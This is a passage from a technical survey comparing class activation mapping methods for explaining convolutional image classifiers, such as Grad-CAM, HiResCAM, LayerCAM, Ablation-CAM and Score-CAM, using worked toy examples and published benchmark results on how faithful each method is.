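- *Sensitivity*: the values that a channel adds to the map, summed over all positions, equal the drop in the class score when the channel's activations are set to zero. (The name is unfortunate, because elsewhere sensitivity means the gradient.)
- *Conservation*: the values of the whole map add up to the class score.

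With a nonlinear head, one weight per channel generally can't satisfy both, so they look for weights that violate them as little as possible. They replace the score with the sum of gradients times activations and ignore ε, along with a similar remainder that describes how the gradients change when a channel is removed. What is left of both axioms holds if each channel's total in the map equals its total of gradient times activation:

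weight of channel k × Σ_{x,y} A_k(x, y) = Σ_{x,y} g_k(x, y) · A_k(x, y)

Dividing by the sum of the activations gives the XGrad-CAM weight:

weight of channel k = Σ_{x,y} [A_k(x, y) / ΣA_k] · g_k(x, y)

This is again an average of the gradient, but each position is weighted in proportion to its activation. Channel 1 of the example is active only at the top left. Suppose a nonlinear head gives it a gradient of 0.5 there and 0 at the other three positions. Grad-CAM averages all four and gets 0.125. XGrad-CAM uses only the position where the channel is active and gets 0.5. If a channel is inactive everywhere, the formula becomes 0/0, so the code by Fu and colleagues adds a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes the weight 0.

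With pooling and a linear head, the gradient is w_k^c/N at every position. The fractions A_k(x, y)/ΣA_k add up to 1, so their weighted average is also w_k^c/N, and XGrad-CAM returns to Grad-CAM. The four-channel example shows where the methods agree:

| Channel | Readout weight | Grad-CAM | XGrad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.143 |
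| 3 | −1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fu and colleagues measured how far each method violates the axioms in the last spatial layer of VGG-16, on the ImageNet validation images. For the sensitivity axiom, they added up the errors over all channels and divided by the total effect of removing the channels one at a time. The result was 0.313 for Grad-CAM and 0.085 for XGrad-CAM. For conservation, the error as a share of the class score was 0.303 for Grad-CAM and 0.051 for XGrad-CAM.

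XGrad-CAM treats the head as linear, as Grad-CAM does, and differs only in how it averages the gradients. Its remaining error of 0.085 therefore comes from the linear treatment, and most of Grad-CAM's larger error comes from the plain average. Saturation as severe as in the single-input example can't be common among the important channels of this layer, at least when one removes them individually. Fu and colleagues found channels for which the linear prediction was poor, but removing them usually changed the score very little. In earlier layers, however, ε was large, so the gradients account for much less of the score there.

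Grad-CAM++ had errors far above 1 on both axioms, which they give as a possible reason for its poor results with two classes. Much of the error is probably due to scale. Grad-CAM++ sums the gradients instead of averaging them, which makes the weights roughly a hundred times as large on a 14 × 14 grid. Normalising the heat map removes this factor, but the two error measures don't correct for it.

The better weights improved the maps only slightly. Masking the top 20% of the map lowered the probability of the predicted class by 49.1% with XGrad-CAM and 46.9% with Grad-CAM. Both took about 0.02 seconds per image. XGrad-CAM also doesn't solve saturation, since any weighted average of zero gradients is zero. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* notes that it still depends on reliable gradients. Later work has continued to vary the average, but according to *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), most methods still assign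 one number to each channel.

### The original evidence for Grad-CAM

The 2016 experiments predate most of these objections and mainly tested whether the maps find objects and whether people can use them. On the ImageNet localisation task, Selvaraju and colleagues reported a top-1 error of 56.51% for Grad-CAM on VGG-16, against 57.20% for class activation mapping on the altered VGG-16. With five guesses per image, class activation mapping had the lower error, at 45.14% against 46.41%.

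These errors include misclassified images, and the altered network misclassified more images than the original (33.40% against 30.38%). Among the images that each network classified correctly, the box was right for about 64% with class activation mapping and 62% with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's narrow lead in top-1 error therefore comes from the better classifier, which the method was designed to keep, rather than from better maps.

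A variant in the appendix casts doubt on the test itself. It takes the absolute value of every gradient, so evidence against a class counts as evidence for it, yet the error fell from 59.65% to 58.19%. (These figures are higher because they use one crop of each image instead of ten.) Selvaraju and colleagues point out that most ImageNet images contain only one class, so the test doesn't penalise a map for highlighting the wrong class.

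The two human studies in the Grad-CAM paper used Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged heat map by the output of guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation traces positive gradients back to individual pixels and produces sharp outlines, but they are nearly the same for every class. In the first study, 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online platform, saw visualisations of photographs containing exactly two kinds of object and had to say which of the two each visualisation depicted. The study used 90 image-class pairs and collected nine ratings for each image. Workers chose correctly in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. The heat map added information about the class, but guessing between the two options would give 50%.

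The second study tested whether explanations help people recognise the better of two networks. It used VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, and only images that both had classified correctly, so workers could not tell the networks apart by their predictions. For each image, 54 workers compared the two networks' explanations and rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to +2, with positive scores favouring VGG-16. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation, which does not use the channel weights, so most of the preference for VGG-16 was present without them.

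The group's experiment with a biased training set is more persuasive. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was relying on gender. After the group added female doctors and male nurses to the training pictures, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

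Only one of the quantitative tests compared the maps with the network's behaviour. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images, recorded how much the class score changed, and correlated the changes with the brightness of the map. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orderings match perfectly, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for class activation mapping. This supports their conclusion that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the earlier methods, but a correlation of 0.25 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

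They also consider it a strength that Grad-CAM withstands adversarial noise, meaning tiny changes to an image designed to fool a network. After such changes, VGG-16 classified a photograph of a dog and a cat as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999, and the probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still marked the dog. This is useful for locating the dog but less reassuring as an explanation, because the map did not reflect the complete change in the network's decision.

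## One weight for a whole map: regions marked that the network cannot use

Grad-CAM replaces a channel's gradients with their mean, so every position of the activation map gets the same weight. This is harmless if the head treats all positions alike, for example by averaging each map and applying a linear layer to the averages. VGG's head instead flattens the last maps into one list, and its first fully connected layer has a separate weight for each entry. Fur in the top left corner can therefore raise the score for "dog" while fur in the bottom right corner lowers it or has no effect.

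### A channel with two positions

A single channel might have an activation of 6 on the left and 1 on the right. The head multiplies the left activation by 1 and the right one by −1, then adds the results to get a score of 5. The gradients are 1 and −1, so their mean is 0. Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by this mean and produces a blank map, although the channel produces the entire score. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives 6 and −1, which add up to the score of 5.

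Now suppose the head does not use the right position, so the gradients are 1 and 0. The score is 6 and comes entirely from the left. The mean gradient is 0.5, and Grad-CAM's map is (3, 0.5). It marks the right position, although no change to the activation there could affect the score. The mark is faint only because the activation is low. If the activations were 1 and 6 instead, the map would be brightest at the right position, which the head does not use.

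| Activations | Gradients | Score | Grad-CAM | XGrad-CAM | Activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 1 | 1, −1 | 5 | 0, 0 | 4.29, 0.71 | 6, −1 |
| 6, 1 | 1, 0 | 6 | 3, 0.5 | 5.14, 0.86 | 6, 0 |
| 1, 6 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5, 3 | 0.14, 0.86 | 1, 0 |

XGrad-CAM, which averages the gradients in proportion to the activations, gives the correct total in every row but distributes it wrongly among the positions. In the first row it marks the right-hand position as evidence for the class, although that position lowers the score. No other weight would fix this, because multiplying a map by a single number keeps the proportions between its positions the same, and a negative number also reverses all the signs.

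### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, trace the problem to the averaging step and leave that step out. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position and then adds up the channels:

heat map(x, y) = ReLU( Σ_k g_k(x, y) · A_k(x, y) )

As before, g_k(x, y) is the gradient of the class score with respect to channel k at position (x, y). HiResCAM takes no more time than Grad-CAM, which already computes all these gradients.

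Draelos and Carin prove that the map is faithful if the network ends in a single fully connected layer and the target layer is the last convolutional one. In such a network, the class score is

S_c = Σ_k Σ_{x,y} w_k(x, y) · A_k(x, y) + b

where w_k(x, y) is the layer's weight for channel k at that position and b is a constant. The gradient with respect to an activation is simply its weight. Before the ReLU, the map therefore shows at each position exactly what the activations there add to the score, and its values add up to the score minus b. If the head pools first, all the weights within a channel are equal, and HiResCAM gives the same map as Grad-CAM and the original class activation mapping. In the four-channel example, nothing changes.

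Draelos and Carin have no such proof for heads with several fully connected layers, such as VGG's. They recommend that anyone who needs a trustworthy explanation in a sensitive application choose a network with only one fully connected layer. For the other heads, the equation of Fu and colleagues shows that if the ReLU is the only nonlinearity, HiResCAM's values add up to the score minus ε, the part that comes from the constants in the head. HiResCAM corrects the averaging over positions, but it still treats the head as linear. A saturated channel, like the fur detector whose gradient is 0 at an activation of 2, therefore contributes nothing to the HiResCAM map, just as it contributes nothing to the Grad-CAM map.

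HiResCAM has a weaker property that holds for every differentiable head. It assigns zero to any position with no connection to the output, because the gradient there is exactly zero.

Faithfulness here is defined relative to the class score, so the softmax shift described in the discussion of readout weights also affects HiResCAM. In the two-position example, adding 1 to every class's weight at the right position changes HiResCAM's map from (6, −1) to (6, 0) without changing any class probability.

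Draelos and Carin also measured how far Grad-CAM departs from HiResCAM in trained networks. They removed the final pooling from ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 and trained these variants on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 object classes. For each class, they report the average distance between a method's map and the locations that the network used. HiResCAM's distance is always 0 because the correct map is defined as the one HiResCAM computes, so this result adds no evidence beyond the proof. Grad-CAM's distances range from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, so ordinary training produces heads that treat positions differently.

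Grad-CAM nevertheless did slightly better at outlining objects. On the ResNet, its overlap with hand-drawn outlines was 31.8%, compared with 29.1% for HiResCAM. On the DenseNet, Grad-CAM's overlap was 29.4% and HiResCAM's was 28.9%. Draelos and Carin also showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk both methods' maps for 250 image-class pairs. For most classes, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's map larger, smoother and more focused on the object.

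Draelos and Carin don't count this in favour of Grad-CAM as an explanation, since a faithful map need not cover the object. They also take HiResCAM's low overlap as a sign that their networks relied partly on backgrounds and accompanying objects. This is less certain, since a network that uses only a dog's face would also produce a map that covers little of the dog.

They explained the predictions of a network that detects abnormalities in chest CT scans. For two lung findings, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, whereas Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. The Grad-CAM maps alone could mislead a radiologist into rejecting the network for relying on the wrong organ.

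### A theorem about an untrained network

Taimeskhanov and colleagues studied the extreme case, in which the network can't use part of the image at all. Their theorem concerns a small network with one convolutional layer of V filters, a ReLU, max pooling over small blocks, and a linear layer with a separate weight for every position. They set all the weights for the lower half of the pooled maps to zero. They draw the filter values and the remaining weights independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², as one might do before training. If V is greater than 20, the expected value of the Grad-CAM map at any position is at least

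(V − 20)/√V · √(h′w′/(16π)) · τ²/(hw) · ‖m‖

Here h and w are the height and width of the activation maps, and h′ and w′ are the same dimensions after max pooling. The last factor, ‖m‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values in the image patch that the filters cover at that position. The bound is positive wherever this patch isn't completely black, and it doesn't depend on whether the position is in the upper or lower half.

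The reason lies in the signs of the channel weights. With a linear head, each channel weight is an average of random numbers that are as often negative as positive. Before the final ReLU, the map's value at a given position is therefore equally likely to be positive or negative, and its expected value is zero. The ReLU removes the negative outcomes, which leaves a positive average. (This argument also works with 20 filters or fewer. The condition is needed only for the numerical bound.)

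The theorem therefore shows only that Grad-CAM treats the seen and unseen halves alike, although the unseen half cannot affect the score. Grad-CAM would highlight a given position in the unseen half for about half of all such random networks and leave it dark for the rest.

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, a summary for the 2025 IJCAI conference, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau name the restriction to untrained networks as the main limitation. In the longer paper, they defend this restriction by citing research in which networks stay close to their initial values during training under certain conditions. They also describe a single linear layer as the dominant design since ResNet. But the theorem applies to heads that keep positions separate, and ResNet pools its maps before the linear layer, so it has no separate weights for the lower half that one could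 set to zero.

### A trained network that cannot see the bottom of the image

To test whether the problem persists in a trained network, Taimeskhanov and colleagues removed the last max pooling layer from a VGG16, which left activation maps of 14 × 14. In the first fully connected layer, they set all the weights for the bottom nine rows of these maps to zero and kept them at zero throughout training on ImageNet.

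The mask covers nine of the grid's 14 rows, or 64%, but it excludes a smaller share of the image because the five remaining rows have large receptive fields that extend far below their own position. Tracing the connections back to the pixels, the group found that only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 rows, or 24%, can't influence the score. The masked network still correctly classified 66.5% of the validation images, against 71.5% for the same network without the mask. The group attributes the small loss to ImageNet photographs usually having their subject in the centre.

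They then made two sets of 100 images. Each set has one image for each of 100 animal classes, with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the unseen part. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. This leaves a noticeable seam, so for STACK-GEN they used an image generator to make more natural pictures of one animal on top of another, then cropped them to fit.

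For each map, they divided the norm of the unseen part by the norm of the whole map. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared values. These are the averages, in percent:

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
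| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Each figure is the square root of the unseen part's share of the map's sum of squared values, not a share of the map's brightness. A uniform map would score 49%, because the unseen part covers 24% of the image and the square root of 0.24 is 0.49. Grad-CAM's 22.7% means that only about 5% of the sum of squared values lies in the unseen part, so its maps are mostly in the right place but contain a clear error. Eigen-CAM, which ignores both the class and the head, does no better than a uniform map.

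Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't use gradients. They run the network again to measure how each channel affects the score. Opti-CAM searches directly for the weights that give the best score when the map masks the image. All three still highlight the unseen animal. Measuring a channel's effect more accurately doesn't solve the problem, because each method still multiplies the channel's entire activation map by a single weight. A channel that responds to fur may get a high weight because of the upper animal, and the same weight then applies where the channel responds to the lower one.

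The images were designed to provoke this error. If the bottom of the picture showed plain ground, the channels that matter for the animal would presumably be less active there, and the map would be darker in the part the network can't see. An ordinary VGG also doesn't ignore its bottom rows completely. The experiment shows that the error can occur in a reasonably accurate network, but not how large it is in everyday use.

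HiResCAM's perfect score follows from its formula, because the masked positions have no connection to the output and so have zero gradients. It correctly identifies the grid cells that the head uses, but not the pixels that those cells depend on. The zero gradients leave its enlarged map blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% cannot affect the output. Pixels in the remaining 37% can change the output through grid cells higher up, which HiResCAM highlights. The lowest of the five grid rows in use covers the image down to pixel row 80, but its receptive field reaches down to row 170.

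### Heads that pool

Many current networks avoid the problem at their last layer because they pool just before a linear classifier. Cai points out that this applies to the layer directly before pooling, which usually isn't the last convolutional layer. A normalisation step and a ReLU normally come between the last convolutional layer and the pooling.

Grad-CAM's map can depend on whether the target layer comes before or after the ReLU. Suppose the last convolution gives a channel the values 2 and −4 at two positions. The ReLU turns these into 2 and 0, and the head averages them and multiplies the result by a readout weight of 2. If the target layer comes after the ReLU, the gradients are 1 and 1, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both give the map (2, 0). If it comes before the ReLU, the gradients are 1 and 0, because the ReLU blocks the negative value. HiResCAM still gives (2, 0), but Grad-CAM averages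 the gradients to 0.5 and gives (1, −2). The −2 can cancel evidence from other channels at that position, even though the head receives a zero from this channel there.

Cai tried both layers on ResNet-18, in the test that keeps only the highlighted part of each image. At the layer directly before pooling, the average drop in probability was 18.7% for both Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. At the last convolutional layer, it was 20.0% for Grad-CAM and 21.5% for HiResCAM. XGrad-CAM had the largest drop there, 48.4%. It divides by the sum of a channel's activations, which can come close to zero when some of them are negative. For a network of this type, the simplest remedy is to use the layer after the ReLU.

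### Are single gradients too noisy?

Cai also defends averaging more generally, arguing that individual gradients may be noisy or vanish, whereas activation maps more dependably preserve the layout of the image. HiResCAM keeps the division of the score among the positions, but it relies on every single gradient. Grad-CAM loses this division but keeps more of what the activation maps contain.

"Noise" here refers to abrupt changes in the gradient between neighbouring positions, or after a tiny change to the image, which can occur when units in the head switch on or off. The backward pass itself computes each gradient exactly. Averaging helps if the gradients scatter around a common value. If the head treats positions differently, averaging removes this information along with the noise. In the masked VGG, the gradients in the bottom rows are exactly zero for every image, so those rows have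 no noise to average out.

Cai's measurements give averaging some support. On an ordinary VGG-16, whose head does distinguish positions, keeping only the highlighted part lowered the probability by 22.7% with Grad-CAM and 25.1% with HiResCAM. Removing the highlighted part lowered it by 38.7% and 35.7%. Grad-CAM did better in both tests, but its maps were also somewhat larger, which helps in both. On the combined measure that penalises size, HiResCAM was marginally ahead (78.4 against 78.1). At the last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM's drop was about 1 point smaller on five ResNet-type networks, while HiResCAM's was smaller on MobileNet-V2. Averaging at late layers therefore seems to do little practical harm in most of these networks, though it could still cause large errors on particular images.

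### Shallower layers and LayerCAM

The problem is worse in shallower layers, which users might choose for their finer grids, because the same edge or texture can appear both on the object and in the background. Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023) argue in *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* that one weight per channel can't distinguish between these locations.

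Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, designed their method for such layers and combine maps from several of them, from coarse to fine. LayerCAM works like HiResCAM but first sets all negative gradients to zero:

heat map(x, y) = ReLU( Σ_k ReLU(g_k(x, y)) · A_k(x, y) )

Qiu and colleagues compared the methods at three depths of a VGG-16, using 2,000 ImageNet images. They kept the half of the pixels that a map ranked highest, blurred the rest, and recorded the average drop in the probability of the class, in percent:

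| Target layer | Grid | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | LayerCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth max pooling | 14 × 14 | 44.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 |
| Third max pooling | 28 × 28 | 72.9 | 51.2 | 27.3 |
| Second max pooling | 56 × 56 | 83.8 | 57.1 | 30.8 |

Grad-CAM's maps become nearly useless at the finest grid, while LayerCAM's get only slightly worse. Qiu and colleagues attribute LayerCAM's decline to noisier gradients in shallow layers. Their own method avoids these gradients by computing channel weights at the last convolutional layer and then passing the result back to finer grids along the connections between layers. With Grad-CAM's weights, this method kept the drop between 18.7% and 19.7% at all three depths.

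LayerCAM's weakness is that it discards negative gradients. In the two-position example with gradients of 1 and −1, it gives (6, 0), which matches HiResCAM except that it omits the evidence against the class. The error can be worse with several channels. In the four-channel example, LayerCAM drops channel 3 because its gradient is negative. The bottom right position then gets 0.375 from channel 2 alone and appears to be evidence for the class, although the channels together lower the score there.

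A test in *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) suggests that this makes LayerCAM depend too little on the classifier. The test replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers and compared the maps before and after for 60 brain scans. A faithful map should change a great deal, giving a low rank correlation between the two maps. The correlation was 0.33 for Grad-CAM and 0.27 for HiResCAM, but 0.92 for LayerCAM. A likely reason is that a sum of many activation maps with only positive weights resembles the overall activation, whatever the weights are. The test used the deepest convolutional layer, so it doesn't show how LayerCAM behaves in the shallow layers it was intended for.

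### SVD-Fusion CAM

*SVD-Fusion CAM* proposes a compromise between one weight per channel and a separate weight for every activation. It arranges the gradients in a table with one row per position and one column per channel. Grad-CAM replaces each column with its mean, which treats each channel as equally important at every position. HiResCAM uses the table as it is. The new method applies a singular value decomposition, which splits the table into a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength. Each pattern combines one spatial profile with one list of channel weights. The method adds up the strongest few patterns and multiplies the activations by the resulting weights, position by position.

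For a small change in the activations, the table of gradients predicts the change in the score. Using a simplified table instead introduces an error no larger than the size of the difference between the two tables times the size of the change in the activations. The paper proves that, among all tables made of at most k patterns, the one made of the k strongest patterns gives the lowest bound on this error. Grad-CAM's table consists of a single pattern with a flat profile, so its bound is never lower than that of the strongest pattern alone. The two bounds are equal only if the strongest pattern is flat.

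By this standard, however, HiResCAM is better still, because it uses the full table and has no such error. In the paper's networks, the strongest pattern contained only 30–35% of the sum of squared gradients, and the five strongest together contained 63–69%, so dropping the rest makes the explanation less exact.

The strongest pattern can give a channel a nonzero weight at a position where the head does not use that channel. Suppose that one channel has gradients of 1 and −1 at two positions and another has gradients of 1 and 0. The strongest pattern gives the first channel weights of about 1.17 and −0.72 and the second 0.72 and −0.45, so the second channel has a negative weight where its gradient is zero. But if the head does not use a position in any channel, as in the masked VGG, that position's row of the table is all zeros and stays so in every pattern. SVD-Fusion CAM would therefore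 leave the unseen rows of the VGG's grid dark, as HiResCAM does.

The argument for dropping the weaker patterns is that maps made without them locate objects better. The paper measures this by lift, the share of the map's brightness inside the marked region divided by the region's share of the image. A uniform map scores 1. On 859 brain scans with tumours, these maps had a median lift of 2.19 at a single layer, compared with 2.02 for HiResCAM and 1.65 for Grad-CAM. On 1,401 photographs from PASCAL VOC, the figures were 1.72, 1.63 and 1.53. But HiResCAM did slightly better in tests on VOC that removed or restored pixels.

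These comparisons use EfficientNet networks and take the output of the deepest convolution as the target, before the activation function. EfficientNet normally pools right after that function. If these classifiers do too, the single-layer differences mostly reflect how each method handles one activation function, and they would disappear if the target were taken after it, where all three methods coincide according to the paper.

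The second part of the method, which adds maps from a layer with a finer grid, gives a clearer result. Many of the tumours are tiny, and those of the pituitary gland cover on average 1.4% of the image, less than one cell of the final 8 × 8 grid. Adding a 30 × 30 layer raised the share of scans in which the brightest point lay inside the tumour from 25.8% to 43.3%. Combining the same layers using a related method with only one weight per channel lowered the share from 20.5% to 18.7%. The finer layer helped only when the weights could differ between positions.

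## The effect of removing or isolating a channel

One can measure the effect of a large change by making it and running the network again, instead of predicting the effect from the gradient. Ablation-CAM switches a channel off, while Score-CAM runs the network on only the part of the image where the channel is active. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same channel.

### Switching a channel off

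Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, proposed the removal test in response to criticism of gradient-based explanations. To find the weight of channel k, the method replaces every value in that channel's activation map with zero, leaves the other maps alone, and runs the head again. If S_c is the original score and S_c⁽⁻ᵏ⁾ is the score without the channel, the weight is

w_k = (S_c − S_c⁽⁻ᵏ⁾) / S_c

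In the four-channel example, the original score is 3:

| Channel | Score without the channel | Drop | Ablation-CAM weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 | −0.167 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Because this head is linear, removing a channel lowers the score by that channel's contribution. The removal effect therefore ranks channels on a single image better than the readout weight does. It is less suitable for a heat map, because it already includes the activation and the common formula multiplies by the activation again, so the map no longer divides up the score.

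Dividing by S_c expresses the drop as a fraction of the score, so removing channel 1 lowers the score by two thirds. All channels have the same divisor, so normalising the heat map cancels it if the score is positive. If the score is negative, the division reverses the sign of every weight. For example, a class with the opposite readout weights (−2, −0.5, 1 and 0) has a score of −3. Removing channel 1 raises this score by 2, yet the channel's weight is still −2/−3 = 0.667. Both classes therefore get the same heat map, although all the evidence for one is evidence against the other. Using the drop without dividing by S_c avoids this error.

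The softmax shift also affects the weights obtained by removing channels. If we add 1 to every class's readout weight on channel 4, the class score rises to 7 and the removal weights become 0.286, 0.214, −0.071 and 0.571. Channel 4 now ranks first, although no probability has changed for any image. Measuring the drop in the probability, or in the difference between two class scores, would prevent this.

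Removal does solve the problem in the earlier saturation example. Switching off the saturated channel lowers the score from 1 to 0, so Ablation-CAM gives the channel a weight of 1, whereas Grad-CAM gives it 0.

### Channels that cover for each other

According to *Cluster-CAM* (Feng, Ji and colleagues, 2023), *Ablation-CAM* argues that its method is immune to saturation. That is true of a single channel but not of two redundant channels. Suppose two fur detectors both have an activation of 2, and the score is 1 − ReLU(1 − a₁ − a₂). Either detector alone gives the full score of 1, so removing one changes nothing and each gets a weight of zero, although removing both would lower the score to 0.

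The opposite error occurs when the head needs both detectors. If the score is ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 3), it is again 1, but removing either detector lowers it to 0. Each detector gets a weight of 1, so the weights add up to twice the score. Removal tests whether a channel is necessary given all the others. To test whether it is sufficient, we have to leave it on and switch the others off. Each detector alone would then give a score of 1 with the first head and 0 with the second.

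In *FD-CAM*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) combine both tests and apply them to groups of channels. They observe that many channels in a layer respond to the same places, so turning off only one may hardly change the score. For each channel, FD-CAM finds the 5% of channels with the most similar activation maps, about 26 of the 512 in VGG-16's last convolutional layer. It then averages the drop in the score when the whole group is off and the score when only the group is on. In the example where either fur detector is enough, the score drops by 1 with the pair off and is 1 with only the pair on, so each detector gets 1 instead of 0.

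But similar activation maps don't imply that the head uses the channels in the same way. Suppose we add a fifth channel to the four-channel example, with the map 8 0 / 0 0 and a readout weight of −1. Its map has the same shape as channel 1's, so the two form a group. Channel 1 adds 2 to the score and the new channel subtracts 2. Switching off both together therefore leaves the score unchanged, even though switching off either one alone changes it by 2.

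FD-CAM then combines the switching score with the Grad-CAM weight. It rescales both to run from 0 to 1 across the channels, multiplies the rescaled Grad-CAM weight by *e* raised to the rescaled switching score, and subtracts 0.5 so that some weights can be negative. In the original four-channel example, with each channel as its own group, the weights are 2.22, 0.61, −0.50 and −0.09. Channel 4 gets a negative weight although the head doesn't use it, because the zero point now depends on the other channels.

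The gain in practice was small. The FD-CAM group ran two tests on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, both of which take pixels in order from the brightest on the heat map to the darkest. Insertion adds the pixels to an uninformative image, deletion removes them from the original, and each test averages the class probability along the way. Insertion minus deletion, where higher is better, was 0.453 for FD-CAM, 0.449 for Ablation-CAM, 0.436 for Score-CAM and 0.424 for Grad-CAM. Part of the lead over Ablation-CAM may come from the added gradient weight, so these figures are weak evidence of how often redundant channels mislead a removal test.

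### Showing only one region: Score-CAM

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, intervene on the photograph instead of on the activation maps. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the network on the photograph and store the activation maps of the target layer.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the photograph and rescale its values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
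3. Multiply the photograph by this mask, pixel by pixel. The parts where the channel is most active stay visible and the rest fades out.
4. Run the whole network on each masked photograph, record the class score, and subtract the score of a blank baseline image.
5. Apply softmax across the channels, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1, and insert them into the common formula.

The softmax in the last step depends only on differences between scores, so subtracting the baseline in step 4 does not change the weights. The softmax also makes every weight positive, so no channel can count against the class. If the activation maps contain no negative values either, the final ReLU has no effect.

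The weights also depend on which number enters the softmax. The algorithm specifies the raw class score, and a difference of 5 between two scores makes one weight 148 times the other. If an implementation uses probabilities instead, no weight can be more than 2.72 times another, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. The heat map then looks much like a plain sum of the activation maps.

This may help explain a disagreement about whether Score-CAM can tell classes apart. Wang and colleagues show a photograph that VGG-16 classifies as a bull mastiff with 49.6% probability and a tiger cat with 0.2%, and their maps mark the right animal for each class. The FD-CAM paper presents a photograph classified as "dog" with 97.12% probability and "cat" with 0.68% as an example of Score-CAM discriminating poorly. Li and colleagues suggest that masking hardly changes a score that is already very low,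 so the weights contain little information about the class.

### A weight for the place, not for the channel

Score-CAM uses a channel only to make a mask. The weight then depends on how the whole network, with all its channels, responds to the visible part of the photograph. Two channels with the same mask therefore get the same weight. Channel 1 of the example has the map 4 0 / 0 0, and the fifth channel introduced above has 8 0 / 0 0. Rescaling turns both into 1 0 / 0 0, so they get the same weight, although channel 1 raises the score and the fifth channel lowers it. The fifth channel also adds twice as much brightness to the map as channel 1.

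We can't compute Score-CAM weights for the four-channel example without knowing the earlier layers, but we can get a rough idea of the weights by assuming that hiding part of the photograph sets the activations there to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Channel 2 has the same value everywhere, so the rescaling formula gives 0/0, and we can take its mask to be the whole image.

| Channel | Visible region | Score of the masked image | Score-CAM weight | Ablation-CAM weight |
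|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top left | 2.375 | 0.33 | 0.667 |
| 2 | Whole image | 3 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Bottom right | −0.125 | 0.03 | −0.167 |
| 4 | Bottom half | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0 |

Channel 4 has no effect on the score, but its weight is higher than channel 3's because channel 2 also responds in the bottom half and adds some evidence there. The resulting heat map is brighter at the bottom right (2.19) than at the top right (1.83), even though the channels together lower the score at the bottom right and raise it at the top right.

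Wang and colleagues designed Score-CAM partly because of a problem they call "false confidence" in gradient weights. They argue that if one channel has a higher weight than another, its region of the image should be at least as important. In their example, three channels have Grad-CAM weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. The channel with the highest weight marks an animal's head, but showing the network only that region raises the class score the least of the three. They suspect that averaging gradients over positions, together with vanishing gradients, causes this mismatch.

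The same reversal can occur when gradient weights are exactly right. In the table above, channel 1 has four times the readout weight of channel 2, but showing its region gives a lower score (2.375 against 3). A gradient weight measures how much the score changes per unit of one channel's activation, while the score of a masked image depends on everything visible in it, so the two need not rank channels in the same order. A high gradient weight therefore does not guarantee that the marked region is sufficient for the class.

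Score-CAM is easier to defend as a method for finding informative regions. RISE, an earlier method, masks the image with thousands of random patterns and averages the patterns, weighted by the scores they produce. Score-CAM replaces the random patterns with ones that follow the contents of the image. When Wang and colleagues hid the half of the pixels that each map ranked lowest, the probability of the class fell by an average of 31.5% with Score-CAM and 47.8% with Grad-CAM. This test scores a partly hidden image, much as step 4 of Score-CAM does, so we should expect Score-CAM to have some advantage.

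### Choosing weights to make the score high: Opti-CAM

Score-CAM tests one channel's mask at a time, but its final heat map combines all the channels and may not keep the class score high. *Opti-CAM* (Zhang, Torres and colleagues, 2023) optimises the combination directly. It assigns each channel an adjustable number and converts these numbers into positive weights with softmax. The weighted sum of the activation maps is enlarged, rescaled and used to mask the photograph. The method then adjusts the numbers step by step to maximise the masked photograph's class score, and repeats this search for each new photograph.

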